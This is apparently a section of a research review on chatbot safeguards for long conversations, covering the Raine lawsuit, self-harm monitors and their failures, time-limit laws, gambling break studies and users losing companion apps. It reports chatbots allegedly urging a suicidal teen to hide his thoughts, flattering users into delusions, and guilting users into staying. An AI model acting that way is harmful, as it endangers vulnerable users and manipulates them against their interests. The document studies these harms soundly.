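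According to the summary in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Adler's advice includes nudging users into new chats, using classifiers, being honest about what the product can do, and having support staff who can respond properly. Once Brooks started asking for help, such staff would have mattered most.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, which disputes the allegations they make in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*.

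The complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by March was spending 3.7 hours a day on it, often past two in the morning. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. The last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0 percent for self-harm risk.

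OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, arguing that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product and argued that Section 230, a US law protecting online services, bars the claims (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's reading of them.

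The case is undecided. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it with other suits against OpenAI, including one by Brooks, in a proceeding to coordinate them. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen such suits in July 2026 and said lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could take years. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

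OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. If that figure is right, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger with a soft interrupt, and Adam continued each time. The two accounts would then differ mainly on whether the company should have done something stronger.

If the allegations are accurate, a monitor set to trip at 90 percent confidence would have tripped 23 times, and one set at 50 percent, 181 times. A running total of flags across sessions could have detected the rise from week to week even if no single message had seemed decisive. By March, a night-time lock on the app would often have interrupted use.

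A turn limit looks like a much weaker safeguard here, because the complaint describes thousands of chats and says that ChatGPT's memory, on by default, carried personal details between them. A daily limit might have acted too late. At their peak, Adam and the chatbot allegedly exchanged more than 650 messages in a day, or about 325 turns, only slightly above the 300 a day that Bing allowed in June 2023.

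Locking the chat at two in the morning would have left Adam, who was 16, alone with the same thoughts. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot urged him to keep those thoughts from his family. If so, alerting a parent might have helped more than locking the chat, and the conversation could have stayed open until someone reached him. The alert might also have failed, because Adam could have moved to another chatbot or stopped writing openly once he knew his parents might be told.

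The complaint criticises OpenAI for telling the model, from May 2024, never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed suicide, and presents the instruction as a way to keep people engaged. But Anthropic also keeps Claude from ending chats with people at imminent risk, and such a policy can be meant to protect them. The instruction seems hardest to defend if the system did nothing beyond continuing the conversation.

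### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company has the logs and little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. But it is hard to judge the size of the problem from the statement, because OpenAI gave no failure rate and no turn number, only "many messages over a long period of time".

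The Raines' complaint cites scores from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. When tested on requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent with single prompts but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The Raines present the gap as proof of a defect that appears over long conversations. But if the second test also used harder requests, length explains only part of the drop. An overall score also doesn't show the turn at which the model failed.

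OpenAI also said it was working on safeguards that hold across several conversations, an issue its later safety summaries address. At the time, its human reviewers could report imminent threats against other people to the police, but OpenAI did not report self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. It planned to add parental controls and was considering letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact.

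### Failures to detect and failures to act

A safeguard can fail because it doesn't notice the danger, or because nothing useful happens after it does. The cases contain both.

| Event | Did anyone or anything detect the danger? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's last image (alleged) | No, it scored 0 percent | No intervention |
| Adam's 377 flagged messages (alleged) | Yes | OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation |
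| ChatGPT's replies to Brooks | OpenAI's tools flag them, but it is unclear whether they did so at the time | No known intervention |
| Brooks's emails to OpenAI | Yes, he reported the harm himself | Generic replies |
| The 69 suicidal messages in the Stanford logs | Often, judging by the replies | The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested help in 56 percent of cases |

The monitor clearly should have flagged the image and did not. If the allegation is right, the software scored the image without the months of messages that would have explained it, and a monitor that scored the two together might have flagged it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was adjusting its classifiers' thresholds, which could fix some failures of this kind.

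Better thresholds would not have helped with Brooks's emails, which required a response from a person with training and authority. Moore and colleagues note that many of their participants went through repeated crises, and suggest that phone numbers for crisis lines may not be enough for everyone. As one alternative, they propose that crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation directly. About 12 percent of the users flagged by the illustrative monitor from the arithmetic of false trips had suicidal thoughts, so responders would review about eight people to find one who needed them. This would take a lot of staff time and let strangers read many private conversations.

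### What case reports leave out

Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, partly through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They don't claim that the 19 people are typical. This selection also leaves out cases where a safeguard worked, because someone who went to bed after a break reminder at turn 200 and felt better in the morning would have had no reason to join the support group or call a lawyer.

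The case reports also lack a comparison group. Suppose that one user in 1,000 falls into a delusional spiral, and that all of those users have had a chat of more than 500 messages. If 2 percent of other users have also had a chat that long, about 5 percent of the people with such chats are in a spiral. If 20 percent of other users have, the figure is 0.5 percent. The case reports would look the same in both situations, but a monitor that tripped at 500 messages would raise ten times as many false alarms per true case in the second.

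The cases also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other factors that accompany it. A person in trouble may talk to a chatbot for longer because of the trouble, and late at night, when nobody else is awake. In Adam's case, the family blames the product's design and OpenAI points to his earlier history, and both could have contributed. The harm may also depend on the model. GPT-4o wrote most of the messages in the Stanford logs, and Moore and colleagues had too little data to say whether GPT-5 did better, though they found sycophancy and delusions in its replies too.

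Operators hold records that could reduce some of this uncertainty. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised cases with independent researchers, including worrying conversations that led to no reported harm. Researchers could then compare someone who came to harm with someone who didn't, after chats that looked equally alarming at turn 100, and find out what each did next.

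## Time limits and break reminders: the rules, and field studies from games and gambling

A timer could have flagged Allan Brooks and, if his parents' account is right, Adam Raine for long use without anyone reading their messages. Companies and lawmakers mostly measure long use in hours, perhaps because a parent can picture two hours more easily than 30 turns.

Most of the rules require only a soft interrupt, such as a reminder that the user can dismiss. The main exception is a California law that, from July 2027, will stop under-18s from chatting after a set time. Few trials have tested either approach on chatbots, so the nearest evidence about how people respond comes from studies of slot machines and video games.

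### Limits that companies chose

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT. During a long session, a small window tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. They can dismiss it with one click. OpenAI gave no fixed interval and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. It doesn't seem to have published how many people stop when they see one.

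Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, went much further. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reports that on 29 October 2025 the company announced a limit of two hours a day for users under 18. It planned to lower the limit over the following weeks and bar them from open-ended chat by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company was facing several lawsuits over harm to young users, and it cited questions from regulators as one reason for the change.

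Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, called the ban a big step in the right direction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Megan Garcia, who sued the company after her son's suicide, said its plan to verify ages meant little until it explained how. Another of the families' lawyers, Meetali Jain, objected that the ban didn't change the company's design incentives, since adults can become dependent too. She also told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed how suddenly losing access might affect teenagers who already depended on its chatbots. The falling limit gave them less than four weeks to adjust, and someone who chatted for five hours a day would have lost three hours immediately.

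### China's two-hour reminder

China's rules for "human-like" AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services, such as companion apps, that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the government's December 2025 draft required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

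The final wording is a little weaker. The law firm City-Yuwa published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 18, the provider must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder can be a pop-up or part of the conversation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this duty as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text it covers all users. Those who show signs of dependence must also get a separate notice that they are talking to an AI.

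Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. It may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. Providers must also offer a special mode for minors with optional time limits, but none of these rules forces an adult to stop.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

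### Three-hour notices in the United States

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. It covers systems that remember a user, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The operator must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, first at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours. The notice doesn't have to mention a break. The state can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, so the penalty for two days could equal the highest Chinese fine.

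California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires break reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. At least every three hours, the operator must suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

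Other states have copied the three-hour interval. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with such laws by mid-2026. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

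These reminders mostly tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, not how long they have been talking. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that Washington's law requires hourly notices but no break reminder, whereas Oregon's requires a break reminder for minors. Both laws take effect in January 2027.

Brooks used ChatGPT for 14 hours a day, so a rule requiring a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human would have given him about four reminders daily. They would have done little for him, because his delusion was about a mathematical formula, and he could have agreed with every reminder and still believed in the formula. A notice that the chatbot tends to praise users' ideas would have been more relevant, but none of these rules requires one.

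A three-hour clock can also miss heavy users. If it restarts with each new chat or after a short pause, someone who spreads a day's use over many short conversations might rarely see a reminder. One person in the Stanford logs had this pattern of use. Gluck notes that California's SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction or specify how long a pause resets the count.

### California's one-hour sessions

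On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that replaces reminders for children with time limits. OpenAI supported the law, which is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). From 1 July 2027, companion chatbots that admit under-18s must by default limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours per day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings.

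The text of the law, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has several details that affect how well this could work.

The daily limit covers all the chatbots one operator controls. A teenager who runs out of time on one company's app can open another company's, so four companies' apps could in principle provide eight hours a day. Adam's alleged 3.7 hours a day would have fit within the combined limits of two.

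The law requires an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages to apply the children's protections to everyone. It can lift the default limits only for people it actually knows are adults, so some adults could lose access after two hours because they didn't want to prove their age.

The session limit doesn't require operators to clear the context. For users aged 16 and 17, the law explicitly allows stored conversations that the user can resume later, as long as the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old could stop after an hour, take a break, and reopen the same conversation with every earlier reply still in it. The law does require memory across conversations to be off by default, which would reduce carry-over into new chats. An operator that turns it on for older teenagers needs safeguards to keep its safety measures from getting worse, and the law lists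 limits on multi-turn conversations as one option. Nothing else in these rules comes close to a turn limit.

The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, flattering them excessively or claiming to understand them because of a special relationship. The tutoring chatbot's reply at turn 52 made almost exactly this last claim.

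Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But if the threat is credible and imminent, the text lets operators either notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk, or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

The new law deletes SB 243's break reminder for minors. Most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them, but the one-hour and two-hour limits don't start until July. Unless another provision delays the deletion, California will apparently have no required break reminder for minors in the first half of 2027.

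New York's second chatbot law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, takes a different approach. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Gluck told LaCasse that the categories are worded so broadly that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A rule about content targets drift more directly than a rule about hours, but a company can prove much more easily that it stopped a session after 60 minutes than that a reply wasn't too friendly.

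### The same evening under each rule

The student opened her tutoring chatbot at eight and closed it just after midnight, having sent 60 messages. If she wrote at a steady pace, she sent about 15 an hour, which would put her mention of her parents at about a quarter to ten and the harmful reply at turn 52 at about half past eleven.

| Rule | What would have happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| China | A reminder to watch the time | 10 pm and midnight (turns 30 and 60) |
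| New York's companion law | A notice that she isn't talking to a human | The start and 11 pm (turn 45) |
| California, SB 243 | A suggestion to take a break, with the same notice | 11 pm (turn 45) |
| Washington, for a minor | A notice that she isn't talking to a human | The start and every hour (turns 15, 30, 45 and 60) |
| California from July 2027 | The session ends, and later she is shut out for the day | After one hour (turn 15) and two hours of use (turn 30) |

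The table applies each law to her chatbot, though it's doubtful that they all cover it. China excludes educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and New York's law applies only to systems that ask about feelings unprompted. Oregon exempts educational software. Washington does too, but only for narrow tools that don't offer open-ended companionship. Gluck thinks California's definition is broad enough to include some tutors. The same product might therefore be outside a law at turn 10, during the algebra, and arguably inside it at turn 40.

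Only California's new limits would have kept her from reaching turn 52 that evening, but they would have shut her out at turn 30, four turns after she first mentioned her parents. A parent could have raised the limit, but she may not have wanted to ask either of them that night.

### Pop-up messages for gamblers

Online casinos have tested break reminders on a larger scale than any chatbot company has reported. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*, studied a casino that began to show a message after 1,000 slot games in a row. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Hardly anyone had stopped at that point before the change. Nine times as many players stopped there afterward, but they were still only about 1 percent of those who saw the message.

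In a follow-up study, *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Auer and Griffiths compared a plain message with one that also told players that few people play for so long and that their chances don't improve as they continue. They used 800,000 sessions for each version. The plain message stopped 0.67 percent of the players who saw it. The fuller one stopped about twice that share, 1.39 percent, so more than 98 percent kept playing with either message.

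Similarly, in experiments on reminders to the model, a reminder had more effect when it contained new information. A chatbot reminder might therefore work slightly better if it told people how unusual a four-hour session is. The gambling studies can't show whether players who quit after the message stayed away or started again ten minutes later.

These figures change the earlier calculation of when a reminder is worth showing. That example assumed that a reminder prevents 30 percent of the harm in a bad chat, which made it worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above 3 percent. Suppose instead that 1.39 percent of people stop and that stopping prevents all the harm for them. With the same weights as before (1 unit for a needless reminder and 100 for a harmful chat), the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 1.39), or about 42 percent. If a needless reminder counts for only a tenth of a unit, the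 threshold falls to about 7 percent. Showing a reminder to everyone after three hours is easy to justify only if dismissing it is almost no trouble.

Reminders may work better on some chatbot users than on gamblers. People who have just played 1,000 slot games are probably among the hardest to stop, while a student who has lost track of time might be glad of a reminder. But the users these laws are mainly meant to protect are more like the gamblers.

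### When a break makes people want to return

A forced break temporarily removes the choice to carry on. *Breaks in Play: Do They Achieve Intended Aims?* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2016) tested such breaks with 141 university students who played blackjack on a computer. Some played without a break, while others had to stop for three or eight minutes. Students who had a break reported stronger cravings to gamble, and cravings were stronger after the eight-minute break than after the three-minute one.

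Probably few of these students had a serious gambling problem, and reporting a craving on a questionnaire isn't the same as playing for another hour. Still, the result is a reason to avoid short, empty pauses. A chat app that locks for eight minutes during a personal conversation might leave someone waiting for it to open again. An overnight limit seems less likely to do this, because the person has time to sleep or do something else, but the experiment didn't test breaks that long.

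Notices that the chatbot isn't human could also do harm. Most companion app users already know that it is software, and some confide in it for that reason, since it can't gossip or look shocked. Repeatedly telling a lonely person that no human is listening adds no information and may make the loneliness worse. The notice could still help someone who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious, as many participants in the Stanford study had. The laws require the notice for both groups, so whether it helps on balance depends on how many users are in each.

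Any message is likely to lose its effect with repetition, as alarms do in an industrial plant. A teenager in Washington who chats for three hours every evening would see more than 80 hourly notices a month, and would probably be closing them unread by the end of the first week.

### China's limits on gaming

The closest precedent for California's two-hour cap is China's attempt to limit video games. From November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

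Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested whether China's limits on playtime reduced heavy gaming in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used records of more than seven billion hours of play, provided by a company in the games industry, to compare how common heavy play was before and after the limits began. They found no credible evidence of a reduction. An account became 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, but the researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling as too small to matter, so they don't claim that the limits made things worse. The stricter limits of 2021 gave a similar result.

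The main weakness is that the records didn't show how old the players were. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the limits halved their number, the total would have fallen by only 10 percent, and a modest rise among adults over the same months could have hidden that. The study also had no comparable group of players without the limits. It is good evidence against a large fall in heavy play overall, but much weaker evidence about what happened to minors.

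It also can't distinguish a limit that doesn't work from one that companies didn't enforce or children got around, for example by playing on a parent's account. This may not matter much to a regulator, because a limit that children easily evade fails whatever the reason. California's law will also depend on age checks, so a 15-year-old using an adult's chatbot account will have no limit.

### Apps that discourage users from leaving

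An app that displays break reminders may also be designed to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. In 37 percent of cases, the reply used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so they are evidently avoidable.

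In experiments with 3,300 American adults, chatbots' manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The people who stayed were mostly curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Some kept typing to object to what the chatbot had written. The farewells also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in the long run.

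The audit doesn't establish that anyone designed the replies to keep users online. A model trained on human dialogue, or on users' ratings, might produce clingy goodbyes without anyone asking for them. But a company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to look for the problem or fix it.

If a pop-up persuades one user in a hundred to leave, but the chatbot answers more than a third of goodbyes with a plea to stay, the pleas could easily cancel the pop-up's effect. Article 19 of China's rules and California's ban on discouraging breaks both address such pleas directly. These provisions may matter more than the interval between reminders because they apply whenever someone decides to leave, even after ten minutes.

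### Time spent and what the model writes

The studies of games and gambling measured whether people stopped or how long they played. These are reasonable measures for a slot machine, which takes a share of every bet and is no more dangerous on later spins than on the first. With a chatbot, the harm depends on what the model writes, which can drift over a session.

A timed break and a reset therefore address different problems. If the student takes an hour off and returns to the same conversation, she may be calmer, but the model reads the same text and is just as likely to repeat its mistake. If she reaches a turn limit and immediately opens a new session, the model starts afresh, but she is still as tired and upset. Ghosh and colleagues' model of fading beliefs supports the longer break, while Mehta and colleagues' finding about the chatbot's influence on itself supports the reset. An operator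 could combine them by closing the session for the night and starting with an empty context in the morning, but no published trial seems to have tested this.

Elapsed time is also a rough measure of the number of turns. In two hours, a student who spends 20 minutes on each equation might reach turn 6, while someone typing quickly to a companion chatbot could reach turn 200. If a model follows its instructions less reliably as the context grows, a two-hour limit stops the student needlessly and the companion user much too late. A clock is better for addressing tiredness or lost sleep, since neither a turn count nor a classifier would detect that it is two in the morning.

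Researchers could learn more from California's new law by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after July 2027, since the two groups are similar in most ways and only the younger will have the limits by default. They would need logs from the operators to see whether the chatbots' replies improved, and surveys to find out what the teenagers did with the time freed up by the limits. The state will also start collecting annual counts of how often each companion chatbot referred a user to a crisis service. If those counts fall after the limits begin, fewer teenagers may have reached a crisis while chatting, or they may have used up their two hours and turned to another app during the crisis.

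## Studies of users who were cut off

California's limits will shut some teenagers out of a chatbot for the rest of the day. Other people have already lost access more drastically, when companies closed companion apps, removed features or barred minors. Researchers have studied their reactions, mostly by reading their online posts. The posts leave little doubt that some people were very upset, but they are weak evidence of how many were, or of whether those people were better or worse off a few months later.

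### Thirty disruptions on nineteen platforms

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's access to an AI companion. Most of the 19 platforms were companion apps, but three were general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT.

| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion or the whole service disappeared | 11 | Soulmate, a companion app, shut down |
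| The company limited how much people could chat or how much history they kept | 7 | Character.AI restricted and then barred under-18s |
| The company narrowed what people could chat about | 5 | ChatGPT began sending sensitive chats to other models |
| The model behind the companion changed | 4 | An update made GPT-4o more flattering |
| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat's app left Apple's App Store |
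| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic role-play |

The seven limits on chatting most closely resemble turn limits and forced endings. Companies imposed five for commercial reasons and two for safety. In four of the seven, users got too little notice to prepare, and in five they got no practical help with the change. Users of the app Chai discovered one limit when they reached it during a conversation, and received an explanation only later. Chai also tried hiding all chat history older than 14 days. Users objected that they went back to old conversations to continue them.

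Do and colleagues judged that all five restrictions on subject matter interfered with the relationship, even though people could still use the service. When ChatGPT began routing sensitive chats to reasoning models, some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred.

### Reddit posts before and after

For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues had a clear start date and enough Reddit posts to measure a change. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected platforms, written between 90 days before each event and 14 days after it. Software scored every post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and grief.

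Their method is an *interrupted time series*. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 posts on a forum sound anxious, and the number has been creeping up by one a month. The method extends that trend past the day of the event, then measures how far the real posts jump above it and whether the gap grows or shrinks. In simplified form, the expected score on day *t* is

baseline + trend × *t* + background + jump + change in trend × *t*,

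where the last two terms apply only from day 0, when the event happens. The background comes from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa over the same days, so that a week of bad news doesn't look like an effect of the event. The model fits all 19 events together, which steadies the estimates for events with fewer posts.

| Measure | Average jump on the day | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
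| Odds that a post expresses anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Odds that a post expresses stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Odds that a post expresses suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Emotional arousal of grief-related language | +0.23 standard deviations | About −0.13 to +0.58 |

These changes are small. On a forum with 50 anxious posts in 1,000, a 10 percent rise in the odds would bring the number to about 55. The intervals for suicidal thoughts and grief include zero, so there may have been no change in either. Do and colleagues report them because both results met their selection rule, which limits how often they get the direction of an effect wrong. No jump in average loneliness or depression met this rule. Stress seemed to fade by about 0.4 percent a day, which would cancel its jump in roughly two weeks, but the interval for that trend also includes zero.

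The scores may also reflect something other than distress. The software that detects suicidal thoughts relies on words and short phrases learned partly from a forum for suicidal people. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one user wrote a plea that became the title of Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. The software could easily misclassify a sentence like that as suicidal.

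The forum's average can also rise without anyone feeling worse, if upset people post more than usual and contented ones don't. Except when people had lost the companion entirely, Do and colleagues included an event only if users were known to have reacted badly to it. Their averages therefore presumably overstate the distress that a typical product update causes.

### What made the reactions worse

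Do and colleagues rated each event on four features: whether it took away something that sustained the relationship, whether it affected a vulnerable group such as children, whether the company gave poor notice, and whether the company failed to offer practical help. Practical help could be a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund, a farewell or mental health support.

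The first feature, whether an event took away something that sustained the relationship, mattered most consistently. After events that did, the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 percent larger than after other events (interval 10 to 91 percent), and the increase for loneliness was 35 percent larger (3 to 77 percent). Oddly, grief-related language was also more positive after these events, perhaps because people were writing fond goodbyes.

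The jump in loneliness was 49 percent larger, with an interval from 7 to 108 percent, where the company offered no practical help. This is the most useful finding for a company that has already decided to end something. But only eight of the 30 events came with any help, so the comparison relies on few cases, and it can't show which kind of help made the difference.

Poor notice made no detectable difference on the day of the event. Depression then rose slightly faster when notice had been poor, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Events aimed at vulnerable groups did not stand out either. There were few of these events, and minors are only some of the people who post about Character.AI, so the average could hide a sharp reaction among minors.

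The study gives no separate estimate for the seven limits on chatting. Three of the seven left the relationship intact by Do and colleagues' definition, so even within this group some limits probably hurt much less than others.

### A warning before the end

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a forced ending. Twenty-six people interacted with an AI companion, which stopped without warning for some of them and with advance notice for the others.

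People who were warned in advance felt significantly less loss (*p* = 0.011), and the biggest difference was in sadness. The warning explained about a quarter of the variation in people's sense of loss that the other variables in the analysis did not explain. It reduced the sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations among people who had formed a stronger one-sided bond with the companion, and by 0.81 among the rest.

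The result is plausible, but 26 people is a very small sample. With 13 in each group, an effect has to be around 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any positive result will look large. The comparison between more and less attached people divides the sample again, perhaps into groups of six or seven. Kim and colleagues also report that the warning did no commercial harm, but a sample this small could miss a sizeable loss of customers.

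This experiment is in one respect more relevant to turn limits than the studies of companion apps. Its participants lost a conversation, presumably with a companion they had just met, and a chatbot user who reaches a turn limit usually loses something similar.

### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. In February 2023, the company removed erotic role-play without announcing it first, though users could still chat with their companions about other things. According to Do and colleagues' account of this research, users felt that the companion had become someone else, they mourned it, and their mental health suffered.

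Users of the Soulmate app had about a week's notice before it closed. In a study by Jaime Banks, summarised by Do and colleagues, most of the 58 respondents described a complicated emotional loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death. Many tried to rebuild the companion on another platform. The notice evidently didn't prevent grief, but we can't tell whether it reduced it without a comparison group that had no notice.

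In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that many people missed for practical reasons. It brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts that used #keep4o, the hashtag of a protest against the removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks, and some expressed both. One person, who had named the model Hugh, wrote "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye".

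Lai also looked at how people described the loss of choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Taking away the choice may therefore make people angrier without making them sadder. But 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who join a public protest have reasons to write dramatically.

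### The Character.AI ban

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) consider the ban a much-needed step, but they report in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that several users described it as "absolute hell".

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) includes similar accounts of age restrictions on companion apps. One user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until they lost access because they were a minor. Others wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users without restricting comfort or storytelling. But in another account, a chatbot kept using sexual language and describing unwanted physical contact in a role-play after the user had said they were underage. Removing access may therefore protect some teenagers while taking support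 away from others.

The ban may not have kept determined teenagers out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age checks as weak and reports anecdotes of young people still getting in with a false age, though these can't show how often it happens. A 15-year-old who registers as an adult would also escape the filters the company had built for teenagers, and may end up with a riskier product than before the ban.

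### Trying to undo the loss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted to know why people reacted so differently to similar events. They collected 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit forums, had a language model pick out those about losing or leaving a companion, and read about 800 closely. Their count of more than 80,000 such posts is probably much too high, because the model flagged 28 percent of all posts, but when the researchers read a random sample of 500, only 10 percent were on the subject.

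The close reading, which is more valuable than the count, showed that people who thought they could reverse the loss of their companion often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded archives of old conversations into new chats, expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who believed the companion was gone for good were more likely to look back on it and move on.

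People who had chosen to leave also seemed to get over the loss more easily. One set strict rules, including no returning to the chat and no "one last message", and said that support from other people made the rules work. Another left after the companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. Neither case shows that choosing to leave makes the loss easier to get over, because people who are ready to leave are more likely to choose to.

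Letting users open a new session at once limits the harm when a safeguard ends a conversation by mistake, but for someone strongly attached to a particular companion, it may start a cycle of endings and attempted revivals. Some people in the Stanford chat logs were already doing something like this when they pasted a saved personality into each new conversation.

### Abrupt refusals

A chatbot can cut someone off without closing the chat by suddenly switching from warm conversation to a scripted refusal and a phone number. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose calling the harm this might cause *abrupt refusal secondary harm*. It is "secondary" because the safeguard adds it to whatever trouble the person already had.

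Ni and Yang compare a chatbot's refusal to a therapist ending treatment suddenly, which is an ethical breach because the client may feel abandoned and stop trusting anyone who offers help. They accept that a chatbot isn't a therapist, since it has no professional duties and the user never agreed to treatment. But users confide in it and feel safe with it, and a refusal may come just after they have disclosed the most. Users may then feel ashamed of having confided in it and be less willing to ask for help again.

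Ni and Yang rely almost entirely on argument. They describe only one case in detail, an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The user had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted, which left the user distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang also quote people from other research who found refusals unpleasant or arbitrary. They acknowledge that there is little evidence and present their idea as something to test.

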